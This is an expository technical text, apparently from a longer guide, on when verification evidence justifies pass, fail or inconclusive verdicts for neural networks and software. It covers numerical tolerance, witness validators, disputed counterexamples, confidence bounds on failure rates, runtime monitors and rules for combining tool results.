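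The effect of a fixed tolerance also depends on the size of a network's scores. In single precision, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.00000024 apart, so a tolerance of one millionth covers about four steps. Between 64 and 128 they are about 0.0000076 apart, so the same tolerance is smaller than a single step and would do almost nothing for a network with scores in that range.

An assessor needs a tolerance in the opposite direction. The competition's version makes a violation easier to accept, whereas a fail verdict should require a violation that rounding can't explain. Suppose someone has proved that rounding changes the margin by at most d on any machine the system may use:

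- If the calculated margin is below −d, the margin in exact arithmetic is negative.
- If the calculated margin is below −2d, the margin is negative on all of those machines, because two of them can differ by at most 2d.

If the margin calculated on any machine is within d = 0.001 of the exact margin, a calculated margin of −0.0015 shows that the network violates the requirement in exact arithmetic, but another machine could still calculate a margin of +0.0005. If the calculated margin is −0.003, the exact margin and the margin calculated on any other machine are also negative.

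Often the easiest solution is to keep searching after the first violation for a larger one. On Network B, an attack might stop at x = 0.5, where the margin is exactly zero, but a few more steps would reach x = 1, where the margin is −0.5. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

Some violations can't be made larger. In the SAT ReLU encoding described earlier, a violation occurs only where an output reaches exactly 1. The inputs there are all 0 or 1, and the calculations use small whole numbers, which a computer represents exactly. A violation with a margin of zero can therefore be reliable if the assessor can show that no rounding took place.

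If the requirement concerns one deployed configuration, an input that violates the property every time it is run on that configuration justifies a fail for it, however small the violation. The violation doesn't have to occur on other machines, and the verdict for other configurations remains inconclusive.

### Independent checkers

Checking a counterexample for a neural network takes one run on the input, but checking one for conventional software can be much harder. The software verification competition SV-COMP has built a separate system for this, which Beyer and Strejček (2026) explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*.

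A verifier that reports a violation in a C program must also produce a violation witness, a file that describes how the program reaches the error. The organisers check that the file has a supported format, matches the reported result and contains no syntax errors. Other programs, called validators, then try to confirm or refute the witness. A witness need not specify every value in the run, so a validator may have to search for some itself. The validator gets 90 seconds of processor time, compared with 15 minutes for the verifier.

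The competition knows the correct answer for each program. If the verifier is right but no validator confirms its witness, the result is "correct-unconfirmed" and earns nothing. The following figures cover only reports of violations, for the three verifiers that did best at finding them:

| Verifier | Correct and confirmed | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symbiotic** | 7,378 | 52 | 2 |
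| **CPAchecker** | 7,668 | 454 | 4 |
| **UAutomizer** | 4,864 | 569 | 7 |

Among these verifiers, an unconfirmed violation report was far more likely to be correct than false, so treating every such report as a false alarm would dismiss hundreds of real bugs. The verdict should be inconclusive, with a note that a verifier reported a violation.

Validators make mistakes too, and they reject good witnesses more often than they accept bad ones. On violation witnesses in the newer formats, the winning validator, Witch, wrongly confirmed none and wrongly refuted 24. CPAchecker, which also takes part as a validator, wrongly confirmed 8 and wrongly refuted 131. So one validator's refutation doesn't show that the program is correct.

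These error counts depend partly on a vote. For many witnesses, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers accept the majority result if at least two validators reached a result and at least 75% of them agree. According to the results page of SV-COMP (2026), 21,753 of the 54,056 violation witnesses in the newer formats (40%) had no settled answer. Of the rest, 17,823 were correct and 14,480 were wrong, so a detailed description of an error is not enough to justify a fail. Most of the wrong witnesses came from a single category, in which all 9,397 were wrong.

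Voting also relies on the validators making different mistakes. Two neural network verifiers produced the same false proofs because they shared a library, and validators could share a fault in the same way. An independent checker should preferably use different software from the tool that found the violation. It should also run the system directly wherever possible, because an assessor who sees the program crash on the given input doesn't need a vote.

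The table gives the verdict when a reported violation fails one of the checks and no other evidence settles the requirement.

| Check | Example of a failed check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The input lies in C** | The starting distance is 64 metres, but the requirement covers 79 to 100 | Inconclusive. The run may justify a fail on a broader requirement |
| **The output violates the written property** | The distance is exactly the required minimum | Inconclusive |
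| **The violation occurs on replay** | It appears only in a faster approximation | Inconclusive for the system under assessment |
| **The violation exceeds numerical noise** | The margin is negative on one machine and positive on another | Inconclusive, except for a specific configuration on which the violation reliably occurs |
| **An independent checker agrees** | A second program can't reproduce the violation | Inconclusive until someone explains the disagreement |

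None of these failures justifies a pass, because there may be a valid counterexample elsewhere in C.

### Valid violations with a disputed meaning

A counterexample can pass every check without convincing people that the system did anything wrong. Suppose a robustness requirement covers an image of a badly written 0, and a small change makes the image look like a 6. A classifier that answers "6" violates the requirement, although a person might well give the same answer.

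Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They call these cases false positives, but "disputed counterexamples" is clearer here because each one does violate the formula. They ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers and used a group of other classifiers to label each counterexample. For handwritten digits, the group had nine classifiers, and a label counted as plausible if at least three of them assigned it. A counterexample was disputed if the verified network's label was among the plausible ones.

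By this measure, 5.7% of the counterexamples were disputed for three classifiers of digits, and 3.4% for three classifiers of small colour photographs. The researchers also inspected the 695 counterexamples for one digit classifier by hand. Their counts imply that 79 (11%) were disputed, slightly less than the 12.86% they state. The group of classifiers had identified only 35 of those 79, so it was a poor substitute for human inspection.

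They then changed the requirement to allow any label that the group considers plausible for the original image, instead of only one. The table compares the two versions for the same classifier on the same 993 images, with an allowed pixel change of 0.03.

| Result | One label allowed | All plausible labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Undisputed violation** | 616 | 660 |
| **Disputed violation** | 79 | 22 |
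| **Proof** | 294 | 307 |
| **Timeout** | 4 | 4 |

Disputed violations fell by 57, but the verifier produced proofs for only 13 more images. For most of the others, it found a different counterexample that nobody would dispute. A questionable counterexample is therefore weak evidence that the network is sound near that image, and it's worth searching for a clearer one before arguing about what the first one means.

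The revised requirement also has a drawback. If the group considers both 4 and 9 plausible for an original image, the requirement allows the classifier to answer "9" for every nearby image, including one that is obviously a 4.

Disputes also arise when C contains inputs outside the operating domain. In the automatic transmission model, a falsifier may generate inputs that apply the throttle and the brake at the same time. A driver could do this, so the organisation can't dismiss such a run merely because it is unusual. It has to decide whether the car must cope with these inputs.

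The competition's sentence classifiers, which take 30 numbers calculated from each sentence, are a harder case. C is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of reworded sentences. If each sentence had only two numbers, and two sentences gave (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which perhaps no sentence produces. A counterexample in this benchmark is a valid fail for the small classifier, but it doesn't prove that a user could type a sentence that causes the error.

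A simulator's approximations can produce a false violation. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s slows by 5 m/s every second, with an obstacle 45 metres ahead. The car stops after 40 metres. A simulator that updates the position once a second, using the speed at the start of each second, calculates 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 metres and reports a collision. With ten updates a second, it calculates 41 metres and reports no collision.

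The error can also cause a violation to be missed. In the earlier example with a starting distance of 64 metres, the same method with one update a second would calculate a final distance of 54 metres instead of 49.

Tools for control systems can guard against this. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the requirement, it analyses that run again with a method that encloses every state the model could reach from that starting point. Sasaki and colleagues explain that the second analysis is needed because simulations are not sound. JuliaReach also uses enclosures when it looks for violations. If the whole enclosure lies on the wrong side of the limit, the violation is real for the mathematical model. Checking whether the model describes the actual car accurately requires measurements on the car.

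### Faults in the system and faults in the requirement

Some engineers would say that every valid counterexample should produce a fail, whatever people think of it, and there is a good argument for this. The organisation agreed to the requirement before it saw the results, and anyone can reproduce the violation. If developers are allowed to explain away a counterexample afterwards, every fail becomes negotiable, and those who built the system usually have the strongest reason to negotiate.

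The argument against recording a fail without checking the counterexample is that engineers may then repair the wrong thing. If an image of a 0 has been altered so much that it looks like a 6, retraining the classifier to answer "0" will make it meet the requirement but classify digits less well.

Keeping the verdict separate from the diagnosis can meet both concerns. The requirement as written is false, so its verdict is fail. The organisation can then record whether the fault lies in the system, the requirement or both. But if the counterexample is a simulator artefact and the requirement concerns the real car, the verdict is inconclusive, because the violation has never occurred on the system under assessment.

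If the requirement is at fault, the organisation should write a new version with its own number and keep the old verdict on record. Someone other than the developers should approve the change, and it should apply to every similar requirement, not only to those that failed. If the new version is weaker, for example because it allows more labels or covers a smaller region, earlier proofs still count, since a network that meets the stricter version also meets the weaker one. Earlier counterexamples have to be checked again. If none of them violates the new version, the verdict is inconclusive until the organisation has a proof or a valid counterexample.

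## When failure needs more, or less, than one counterexample

One valid counterexample justifies a fail verdict on the basic requirement because it has the form "for every x in C, h(x) > 0". Many safety requirements have a different form. For instance, a limit on the failure rate allows some violations, and a fail verdict on a requirement that a safe action exists requires a proof that there is none. Even the basic requirement can be shown to fail without identifying the input that violates it.

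### Requirements that a safe action exists

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 metres away, and the requirement is that some braking level up to 8 m/s² stops it in time. Braking at *a* m/s² takes 200/*a* metres, so an engineer who tries 4 and 5 m/s² gets stopping distances of 50 and 40 metres. Both attempts end in a collision, but the verdict is inconclusive because other braking levels might work. A third attempt at 7 m/s² stops the car in 28.6 metres, and that one example justifies a pass.

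If the obstacle is only 20 metres away, a fail verdict needs a proof that covers every braking level. Here the proof is short, because even the shortest stopping distance, at 8 m/s², is 25 metres.

The inequality between bounds and tests also changes direction. Let M be the best margin that any action achieves, S the best margin found in a test, and U a guaranteed upper bound on the margin of every action. Then

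**S ≤ M ≤ U**

The requirement passes if S is positive and fails if U is zero or negative.

Requirements often combine the two forms, as in "from every starting state, some braking level avoids a collision". A counterexample is then a starting state together with a proof that no braking level works there. A simulated crash from that state doesn't prove this, since the car might have avoided the collision by braking harder. A proof that one fixed response works from every starting state is enough for a pass. For example, full braking works if the car never exceeds 20 m/s and the obstacle is always at least 30 metres away.

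### Limits on the failure rate

Safety engineers often specify a tolerable hazard rate instead of requiring that a hazard never occur. Kaindl and Kramer say this is because engineers can't guarantee that no harm will ever happen, and because a classifier that learns from examples will always make some errors.

Suppose a component may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, and an engineer tests it on 3,000 independent cases drawn from its operating domain. If k of them fail, two equations give an upper bound U and a lower bound L on the true failure rate, each with 95% confidence:

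**P(k or fewer failures, if the rate is U) = 0.05**

**P(k or more failures, if the rate is L) = 0.05**

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, where the probability of exactly i failures in n tests is C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With no failures, L is zero and the first equation reduces to (1 − U)^3000 = 0.05. The 3/n rule approximates the solution for U.

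| Failures in 3,000 tests | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict on "at most 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 0.0998% | Pass |
| **1** | 0.0017% | 0.158% | Inconclusive |
| **6** | 0.087% | 0.394% | Inconclusive |
| **7** | 0.110% | 0.438% | Fail |
| **8** | 0.133% | 0.481% | Fail |

One failure therefore doesn't justify a fail verdict, although it would refute "the component never fails". Eight failures do justify one, because a component that met the limit would produce eight or more at most 1.2% of the time.

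The organisation has to choose the confidence level before testing. Each bound here has its own 5% chance of error. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between the two bounds. This raises the upper bound for zero failures to 0.123%, so the same failure-free run would be inconclusive, and the engineer would need about 3,700 failure-free tests for a pass.

The verdict also depends on the formula used to calculate the bounds. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reviewed tools that estimate probabilities from simulations and found that many use methods whose error rates are higher than stated. One is the textbook Wald interval, which treats the observed rate as approximately normally distributed. For one failure in 3,000 tests, its upper bound is 0.088%, so the component would pass. But a component with a failure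 rate just above 1 in 1,000 has about a 20% chance of failing at most once in 3,000 tests, so the Wald formula would wrongly pass it about 20% of the time instead of the stated 5%. The equations above give the Clopper-Pearson bounds, which Budde and colleagues list among the sound methods.

Extra tests can invalidate the calculation too. One failure in 4,750 tests would justify a pass if the engineer had planned 4,750 tests from the start. If the engineer plans 3,000 and adds 1,750 only after seeing one failure, a component with a failure rate just above the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

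Some statistical tests answer only yes or no. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes the usual compromise, an "indifference region" around the limit within which either answer is acceptable. If that region ran from 0.05% to 0.15%, a component with a failure rate of 0.14% could pass a requirement of at most 0.1%. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (2006) introduced a method that limits the probability of error in every case by sometimes reporting an undecided result. This suits a safety assessment better because a rate close to the limit then leads to an inconclusive verdict.

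### Shares of a fixed set

A requirement can also apply to a minimum share of a known list, such as "the classifier is robust on at least 90% of these 1,000 images". Suppose a verifier certifies 870 images, a falsifier finds valid counterexamples for 60, and 70 remain undecided. The true share is then between 87%, if all 70 are violations, and 94%, if none are.

| Required share | Verdict | Reason |
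|---|---|---|
| **85%** | Pass | The 870 certificates exceed the 850 needed |
| **90%** | Inconclusive | The true share could be on either side of 90% |
| **95%** | Fail | The 60 violations exceed the 50 allowed |

The range follows from counting, so it has no confidence level. At the 90% threshold, 30 more certificates would produce a pass and 41 more counterexamples would produce a fail.

If the requirements cover all future images and the 1,000 images are a random sample of them, sampling error widens the range to about 85.1–95.2%, with 95% confidence in each bound. The 85% requirement still passes, but the 95% requirement becomes inconclusive.

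### What a finite run can settle

No finite observation alone refutes the requirement that a vehicle eventually stops, because a vehicle still moving after an hour could stop a minute later.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three results for a monitor, a program that watches one run of a system and checks it against a requirement:

- True, if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement.
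- False, if no possible continuation satisfies it.
- Inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

One of their examples is a program that must not start a new thread (a parallel strand of execution) before it finishes initialising. If a thread starts first, the result is false whatever happens later. If initialisation finishes first, the result is true. Until either happens, the result is inconclusive.

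Even when the verdict is inconclusive, the requirement has a definite answer for the complete run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) therefore treats "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value rather than a third truth value.

| Requirement on one run | Can a finite observation confirm it? | Can a finite observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| **The speed always stays below 120** | No | Yes |
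| **The vehicle eventually stops** | Yes | No |
| **The vehicle stops again and again, forever** | No | No |
| **The vehicle stops within 10 seconds** | Yes | Yes |

The third kind is common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 specifications from a survey of practical requirements, and 43 of the monitors could only return "inconclusive".

A monitor's result also applies only to the run it monitored. If the vehicle is required to stop in every run, one "false" result justifies a fail, but one "true" result doesn't justify a pass.

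Engineers can still refute "the vehicle eventually stops" if they know enough about the system to tell when it has returned to an earlier state. Suppose a faulty controller brakes from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, accelerates back to 2 m/s and then brakes again. If speed and controller mode are the model's complete state, the vehicle returns to the same state each time. The same inputs can therefore take it round the loop forever, and the counterexample is the path into the loop together with the loop itself.

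Bauer and colleagues warn that seeing the same state twice in a log usually doesn't prove such a loop, because the log records only some of the variables. A timer that isn't logged, for example, might cut the motor after 50 cycles. The assessor needs the complete state, or a proof that the unlogged variables can't end the loop.

Some violations never repeat a state. Suppose a vehicle is required to stop eventually, but it starts at 20 m/s and halves its speed every second. After ten seconds it is moving at about 0.02 m/s, and in exact arithmetic it never stops. Only a proof about the mathematical model can show that the vehicle violates the requirement.

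A deadline makes such a requirement much easier to test. If the vehicle must stop within 10 seconds, one run in which it is still moving after 10 seconds is a counterexample. Bauer and colleagues extend their three results to a logic with time limits. However, adding a deadline also makes the requirement stricter. A vehicle that takes 12 seconds to stop fails the new requirement but satisfies "eventually stops", so the organisation should record the two verdicts separately.

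If there is no suitable deadline, a monitor can replace the hard verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score, as Fischer (2025) proposes in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*. The prediction can help an operator decide whether to intervene. It is guaranteed to become correct eventually, but there is no time limit on that guarantee, so the recorded verdict should still be "inconclusive", with the prediction beside it.

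### Requirements that compare two runs

Equal treatment can't be judged from one run. Suppose a lender requires that two applications which differ only in the applicant's sex receive credit scores within 0.05 of each other. If s(x) is the score for application x, the margin for a pair is

**h(x, x′) = 0.05 − |s(x) − s(x′)|**

Scores of 0.62 and 0.48 give a margin of −0.09. Neither score is a violation on its own, so the counterexample is the pair. Besides the usual checks, the assessor has to confirm that the two applications differ only in the permitted way and that the same version of the system scored both.

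A verifier can treat this as an ordinary "every input" requirement by running two copies of the network side by side and treating each pair of inputs as one larger input. Computer scientists call requirements that relate several runs hyperproperties. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) provides a system for proving and disproving them in programs.

Two similar requirements need more evidence than one pair of runs. If the scoring system is random, two runs may differ by chance, so the assessor has to compare many runs of each application. If the lender requires that approval rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points, one unequal pair is almost no evidence about the overall rates, so the assessor needs statistical bounds like those for a failure rate.

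### Violations proved without naming an input

Suppose a program divides by x² − 2, so this expression must not be zero for any x from 1 to 2. It is −1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, so both tests satisfy the requirement. But the expression is continuous, so it can't go from negative to positive without reaching zero somewhere in between. This argument, the intermediate value theorem, refutes the requirement without identifying the x where it fails. The same reasoning applies to ReLU networks, which are continuous in real-number arithmetic.

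Here the point is √2, which no floating-point number represents exactly. In double precision, the calculated result goes from about −4 × 10⁻¹⁶ at one number to about +4 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the next, and is never zero. The proof therefore justifies a fail for the real-number formula, but the deployed program meets the requirement as written. A more useful requirement would keep the result at least 0.001 away from zero. The input 1.4142 is an ordinary counterexample to that version, since it gives about −0.00004.

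A verifier can also prove that every input in a region violates the requirement, by showing that an upper bound on the margin is zero or negative. Network B has the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x). For x between 0.6 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0.6, so the margin is at most −0.1. An assessor can then get a counterexample by running the network on any input in the region, such as x = 0.8, where the margin is −0.3. If that input satisfied the requirement, the proof would be wrong. The region must not be empty, as with a proof of safety.

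### Incorrectness logic

Programmers often reason about a bug without a specific input. In *Incorrectness logic* (2020), Peter O'Hearn gives the example of a programmer who asks whether a large string will crash a program, without saying which string. The paper sets out formal rules for proving that bugs exist.

Hoare logic, the classic system for proving programs correct, over-approximates the final states that a program can reach. Incorrectness logic under-approximates them with a set of states, each of which the program can reach from some permitted starting state. If any state in that set is an error, the error can really happen.

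Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, give the example of a program that starts with y = 0 and sets y to 42 if x is even. The program can reach every state in which y is 42 and x is even, but none in which y is 42 and x is odd. If the requirement is that y must never become 42, knowing that the even states are reachable is enough to refute it, without choosing a value for x.

*Outcome Logic* (2023) illustrates why an ordinary correctness proof can't show that an error is reachable. Its example is a program that requests memory, which may fail, and then writes to it. Hoare logic can prove that the program ends either normally or with an error, but this would also be true of a program that never failed. Incorrectness logic can leave out the normal ending and prove that the error is reachable.

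Such proofs are most useful when a violation is hard to reproduce. Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026), in *Mizzle*, describe a faulty stack, a list to which two threads each add an item and from which each then removes one. A thread should install its new list only if the stack hasn't changed since it read it, but the code compares the stack with a fresh copy instead of the one the thread first read. The failure occurs as follows:

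1. Both threads read the empty stack.
2. Thread 1 installs a list that contains its item.
3. Thread 2 reads the stack again, finds that it matches the fresh copy, and installs a list that contains only its own item.
4. Thread 1's item has disappeared, so one of the two removals finds the stack empty.

On an eight-core computer, triggering this failure often took more than a thousand runs. A proof in the logic Mizzle specifies the order of steps, and a proof assistant checks that the program can follow it. The researchers designed Mizzle for language models that report bugs, so that each report comes with a checkable proof. In their tests, a language model certified planted bugs for less than a dollar each on average, and found and certified two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library.

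A special scheduler could also replay the order of steps, but Moine and colleagues point out that a replay covers only the current version of every component. Their proofs can use a library's specification to reveal failures that the specification permits, even if today's version never produces them. Such a proof justifies a fail on "the program works with any library that meets this specification". The verdict for the installed version stays inconclusive unless the proof also covers that version's behaviour.

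### Whether an assessor should accept a proof of violation

The main reason to insist on a concrete counterexample is practical, because a counterexample is easy to check and engineers need one to find and repair the fault. Another reason is that a proof may describe a model that differs from the deployed system, as in the √2 example. Mizzle, for instance, covers only part of OCaml and assumes a simplified model of memory.

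A proof of violation is still logically no weaker than a proof of safety. An organisation that accepts a verifier's proof for a pass would be inconsistent to reject an equally well-checked proof for a fail. Rejecting it would also leave the requirement marked "inconclusive" despite good evidence of a violation, and someone might approve a release based on that verdict.

An assessor should therefore accept a proof of violation if it meets the same conditions as a proof for a pass, including that the method is sound and that what was analysed matches the deployed system. The assessor should still ask for a concrete input or run that violates the requirement when one is easy to obtain, as it is when a whole region violates it. If the proof doesn't meet the conditions and nobody can produce a counterexample, the verdict is inconclusive.

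| Requirement | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail | Example of an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every input in C has the property** | A proof that covers C | One valid counterexample, or an accepted proof that one exists | A search that finds no violation |
| **Some safe action exists** | One action shown to be safe | A proof that no action is safe | A search that finds no safe action |
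| **Every state has a safe action** | A proof that covers every state | One state, with a proof that no action is safe there | A crash after one particular action |
| **The failure rate is at most r** | An upper confidence bound no higher than r, or a proof that the true rate is no higher | A lower confidence bound above r, or a proof that the true rate is higher | Bounds on either side of r |
| **At least k of N listed cases have the property** | Proofs for k cases | Counterexamples for more than N − k cases | Too many undecided cases |
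| **Every run eventually reaches a goal** | A proof that covers every run | A run with a repeatable loop that avoids the goal, or a proof that some run never reaches it | A long run that hasn't reached the goal yet |
| **Every run reaches a goal by a deadline** | A proof that covers every run | One run that misses the deadline | Many runs that meet the deadline |
| **Every matching pair is treated alike** | A proof that covers every pair | One valid pair treated differently | Many pairs treated alike |

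## Combining several results into one verdict

An organisation often runs several tools on the same requirement and gets different results. One verifier may time out where another finds a proof, while a falsifier searches for hours without finding a counterexample. The organisation needs a rule for combining these results into one verdict, and it should choose that rule before it sees the results.

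### The rule for a single requirement

This rule applies to the basic requirement, that a property holds for every input in a region C. It takes verifier results, falsifier results and ordinary tests. For each result, the organisation records:

- the versions of the requirement and the system
- the tool, its version and its settings
- the scope, meaning the part of C that the result covers
- the answer, with the proof log or the exact input
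- the reason the tool stopped

Protocol testers keep a similar record, the conformance log. ETSI defines it as a human-readable record with enough information to verify the verdicts.

The verdict then takes four steps:

1. Set aside every result for a different version of the requirement or the system.
2. If there is a valid counterexample, record a fail.
3. Otherwise, if accepted proofs together cover all of C, record a pass.
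4. Otherwise, record an inconclusive verdict with a reason code.

Counterexamples are valid and proofs are accepted if they meet the conditions in the earlier sections. However, if a reported violation contradicts a proof, the proof is not accepted until someone explains the disagreement.

Suppose C contains every x from −1 to 1, and the record shows these results:

| Tool | Scope | Answer | Reason for stopping |
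|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier A** | All of C | None | Time limit |
| **Verifier B** | −1 to 0 | Proof | Finished |
| **Falsifier** | All of C | No violation found | Used all its restarts |
| **Test suite** | 500 inputs | No violation found | Finished |

The verdict is inconclusive because no proof covers the inputs above 0. If verifier B later proves the property from 0 to 1, the verdict becomes a pass. Verifier A's timeout stays in the record but no longer affects the verdict, because a failed proof attempt doesn't weaken a successful one.

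The steps determine which result takes precedence, but the organisation can run the tools in any order. Starting with the fastest tool usually saves time. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the verifier NNV first samples a fixed number of inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a loose proof method, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible.

Tests that find no violation can still expose a faulty proof. If a verifier reports that the margin is at least 0.4 throughout C and a test in C gives a margin of 0.2, the test satisfies the requirement but the verifier's bound is wrong. The organisation should reject the proof. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, compares sampled runs with its own bounds to detect such faults.

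### Reason codes

An inconclusive verdict is more useful if it records why each tool stopped.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose bound** | The verifier finished, but its lower bound was not positive | Linear relaxation gives −0.25 for a network whose true minimum is 0.25 |
| **Timeout** | The verifier reached its time limit | Branch and bound has 300 pieces left after 1,000 seconds |
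| **Unsupported operation** | The tool can't analyse part of the network or the formula | A verifier for ReLU networks receives a vision transformer |
| **Tool error** | The tool crashed, ran out of memory or produced unreadable output | The log ends without an answer |
| **Partial coverage** | Proofs cover only some of C | A proof covers −1 to 0, but C extends to 1 |
| **Unresolved conflict** | Two results disagree, and nobody knows why | A violation appears on one machine but not on another |

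A requirement can have several codes because different tools may stop for different reasons. "Loose bound" and "timeout" overlap, since a verifier with tighter bounds might have finished in time. The code should describe what stopped the tool, which is recorded in the log. The deeper cause can be investigated later.

A script that reads the logs can record a tool error as an answer. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out the rules for a contest between satisfiability solvers. The organisers count a "sat" or "unsat" response even if the solver then crashes, and they read error messages together with ordinary output, so they warn developers not to print either word by accident. In verification, where "unsat" means a proof, a script might record a crash message such as "could not build unsat core" as a pass.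 An organisation can prevent this by requiring a normal exit and an answer in a fixed place in the output.

### When a proof and a counterexample conflict

If a verifier reports a proof and someone finds a valid counterexample, the requirement fails. The organisation should then find out why the two results disagree.

A proof and a counterexample can both be correct. For example, a proof about real-number arithmetic doesn't rule out a violation that rounding causes in the deployed system. In that case the verifier isn't at fault, but other passes for the deployed system may also assume exact arithmetic. The organisation should reopen those that don't allow for rounding.

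If the verifier did produce a false proof, every pass that relies on that verifier is in doubt. Suppose 90 of an organisation's passes came from one version of a verifier, and one turns out to be wrong. That requirement fails, and the other 89 become inconclusive until engineers find the cause. If they trace the error to pooling layers, and 20 of the 89 proofs involve such layers, the organisation can restore the other 69 passes, but the 20 need new proofs. If the fault is in a library, passes from other verifiers that use it need the same treatment. A pass can stay in place if an independent checker accepted its proof log and the checker doesn't rely on the faulty part of the verifier.

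A single error may justify reopening 89 verdicts because it may be a sign of others. In the 2026 neural network competition, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result in the regular track and 1,982 correct proofs. But the competition usually detects a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so there may be other errors that it missed. SMT-COMP is stricter still in its overall ranking. Winterer and colleagues explain that any error makes a solver "untrustworthy" for the whole division, a group of related problems.

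Some reported violations are too close to the boundary to justify overturning a proof. In the neural network competition's 2025 scores that allowed a tolerance, such violations could still do so. Ladner and colleagues explain how the 2026 rules prevent this.

The organisers ran every reported input in a fixed software environment and sorted the results as follows:

| Input in C? | Output in the fixed environment | Points for the tool | Can it overturn a proof? |
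|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Violates the property exactly | Full | Yes |
| **Yes** | Comes within 0.0001 of a violation | Full | No |

Under the second row, a near miss does not count against a correct proof, but both tools still receive points for contradictory answers. An assessor, however, has to resolve the contradiction. If the proof establishes a margin larger than any possible rounding error, the near miss is harmless and the pass stands. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive, with the code "unresolved conflict".

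### Proofs that cover part of the region

A proof for 98% of C leaves the whole requirement inconclusive, because every violation may lie in the other 2%. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 and a verifier proves the property from 0 to 0.98. Two possible margins are

**h(x) = 1.01 − x and h(x) = 0.985 − x**

Both functions are positive over the certified 98% of the inputs. The first stays positive up to x = 1, so the requirement holds. The second reaches zero at x = 0.985 and is negative beyond it, so the requirement fails. The 98% is not the probability that the requirement holds, because nobody drew the certified inputs at random.

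The percentage of the input region's volume that a proof covers can be especially misleading for images. If a verifier proves a property after narrowing the range of each of 3,072 pixel values by 1%, the proof covers 0.99^3072 of the original volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion, even though each pixel value can still vary over 99% of its original range. Narrowing each range by only 0.0007% still removes about 2% of the volume.

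A pass for the narrower requirement "x from 0 to 0.98" is useful if the organisation can describe the certified part and tell when an input falls inside it. A list of 40,000 scattered boxes from a branch-and-bound run may technically justify a pass, but few readers could tell which inputs it covers.

Proofs from different tools can together justify a pass if they concern the same version of the system and leave no gaps. If one proof covers every x below 0.5 and another covers every x above 0.5, neither covers x = 0.5. The organisation should check that the union of the certified parts covers all of C instead of adding up their percentages.

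### Requirements with several parts

A requirement often combines smaller ones. For example, an emergency braking system may have to detect an obstacle, brake hard enough and alert the driver. If each part has its own verdict, three-valued logic gives the verdict for the combination:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | **Pass** | Pass | Pass |
| **Pass** | **Inconclusive** | Inconclusive | Pass |
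| **Pass** | **Fail** | Fail | Pass |
| **Inconclusive** | **Inconclusive** | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| **Inconclusive** | **Fail** | Fail | Inconclusive |
| **Fail** | **Fail** | Fail | Fail |

The table is easy to remember if we rank the verdicts from lowest to highest as fail, inconclusive and pass. "A and B" takes the lower of the two verdicts, and "A or B" takes the higher. "Not A" swaps pass and fail and leaves inconclusive unchanged. *Timed systems behaviour and conformance testing* (Baumgarten, 1996) uses the same ranking for protocol tests.

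If the braking system passes on braking force, fails on the alert and is inconclusive on detection, the whole requirement fails. Further work on detection can't change that. If the alert had passed, the verdict would be inconclusive.

A requirement with many parts is therefore less likely to pass as a whole. Suppose a requirement has 20 parts, all true, and the verifier has a 5% chance of returning an inconclusive result for each one. If these outcomes are independent, the probability of a complete pass is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

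Splitting a requirement at an "or" and verifying the parts separately can give the wrong verdict. An assessor can split at an "and", because "for every input, A and B hold" means the same as "A holds for every input, and B holds for every input". But "for every input, A or B holds" can be true even if neither A nor B holds for every input. For example, the 2026 competition has a benchmark on an object detector that outputs many boxes, at least one of which must still identify the object after a small change to the image. Suppose box 1 misses the object after one change and box 2 misses it after another. Then "box 1 always identifies it" and "box 2 always identifies it" both fail, but the combined requirement may still hold, because box 2 may succeed wherever box 1 fails. The table therefore applies only when A and B are complete statements with their own verdicts.

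The table can also be too cautious because it leaves out how the parts are related. If A is inconclusive, so is "not A", and the table makes "A or not A" inconclusive, although it is always true. Similarly, if a backup controller starts exactly when the main one exceeds a limit, separate verdicts on the two controllers could both be inconclusive even if a proof about the pair is easy. An accepted proof of the complete requirement should therefore replace an inconclusive verdict from the table.

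### Verdicts in protocol testing

The standard ISO/IEC 9646 applied the verdicts pass, inconclusive and fail to communication protocols in the early 1990s. A tester exchanges messages with an implementation and assigns a verdict based on what it observes. According to ETSI, a fail requires either a demonstrated breach of a requirement that the test targets or at least one invalid event. A test can therefore fail because of a fault it wasn't designed to find. In the scheme described here, an assessor would record that fault against the requirement it violates.

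Baumgarten defined these verdicts mathematically. The verdict is fail if a correct implementation could not have produced the observed result, pass if every behaviour that could have led to the result is valid, and inconclusive otherwise.

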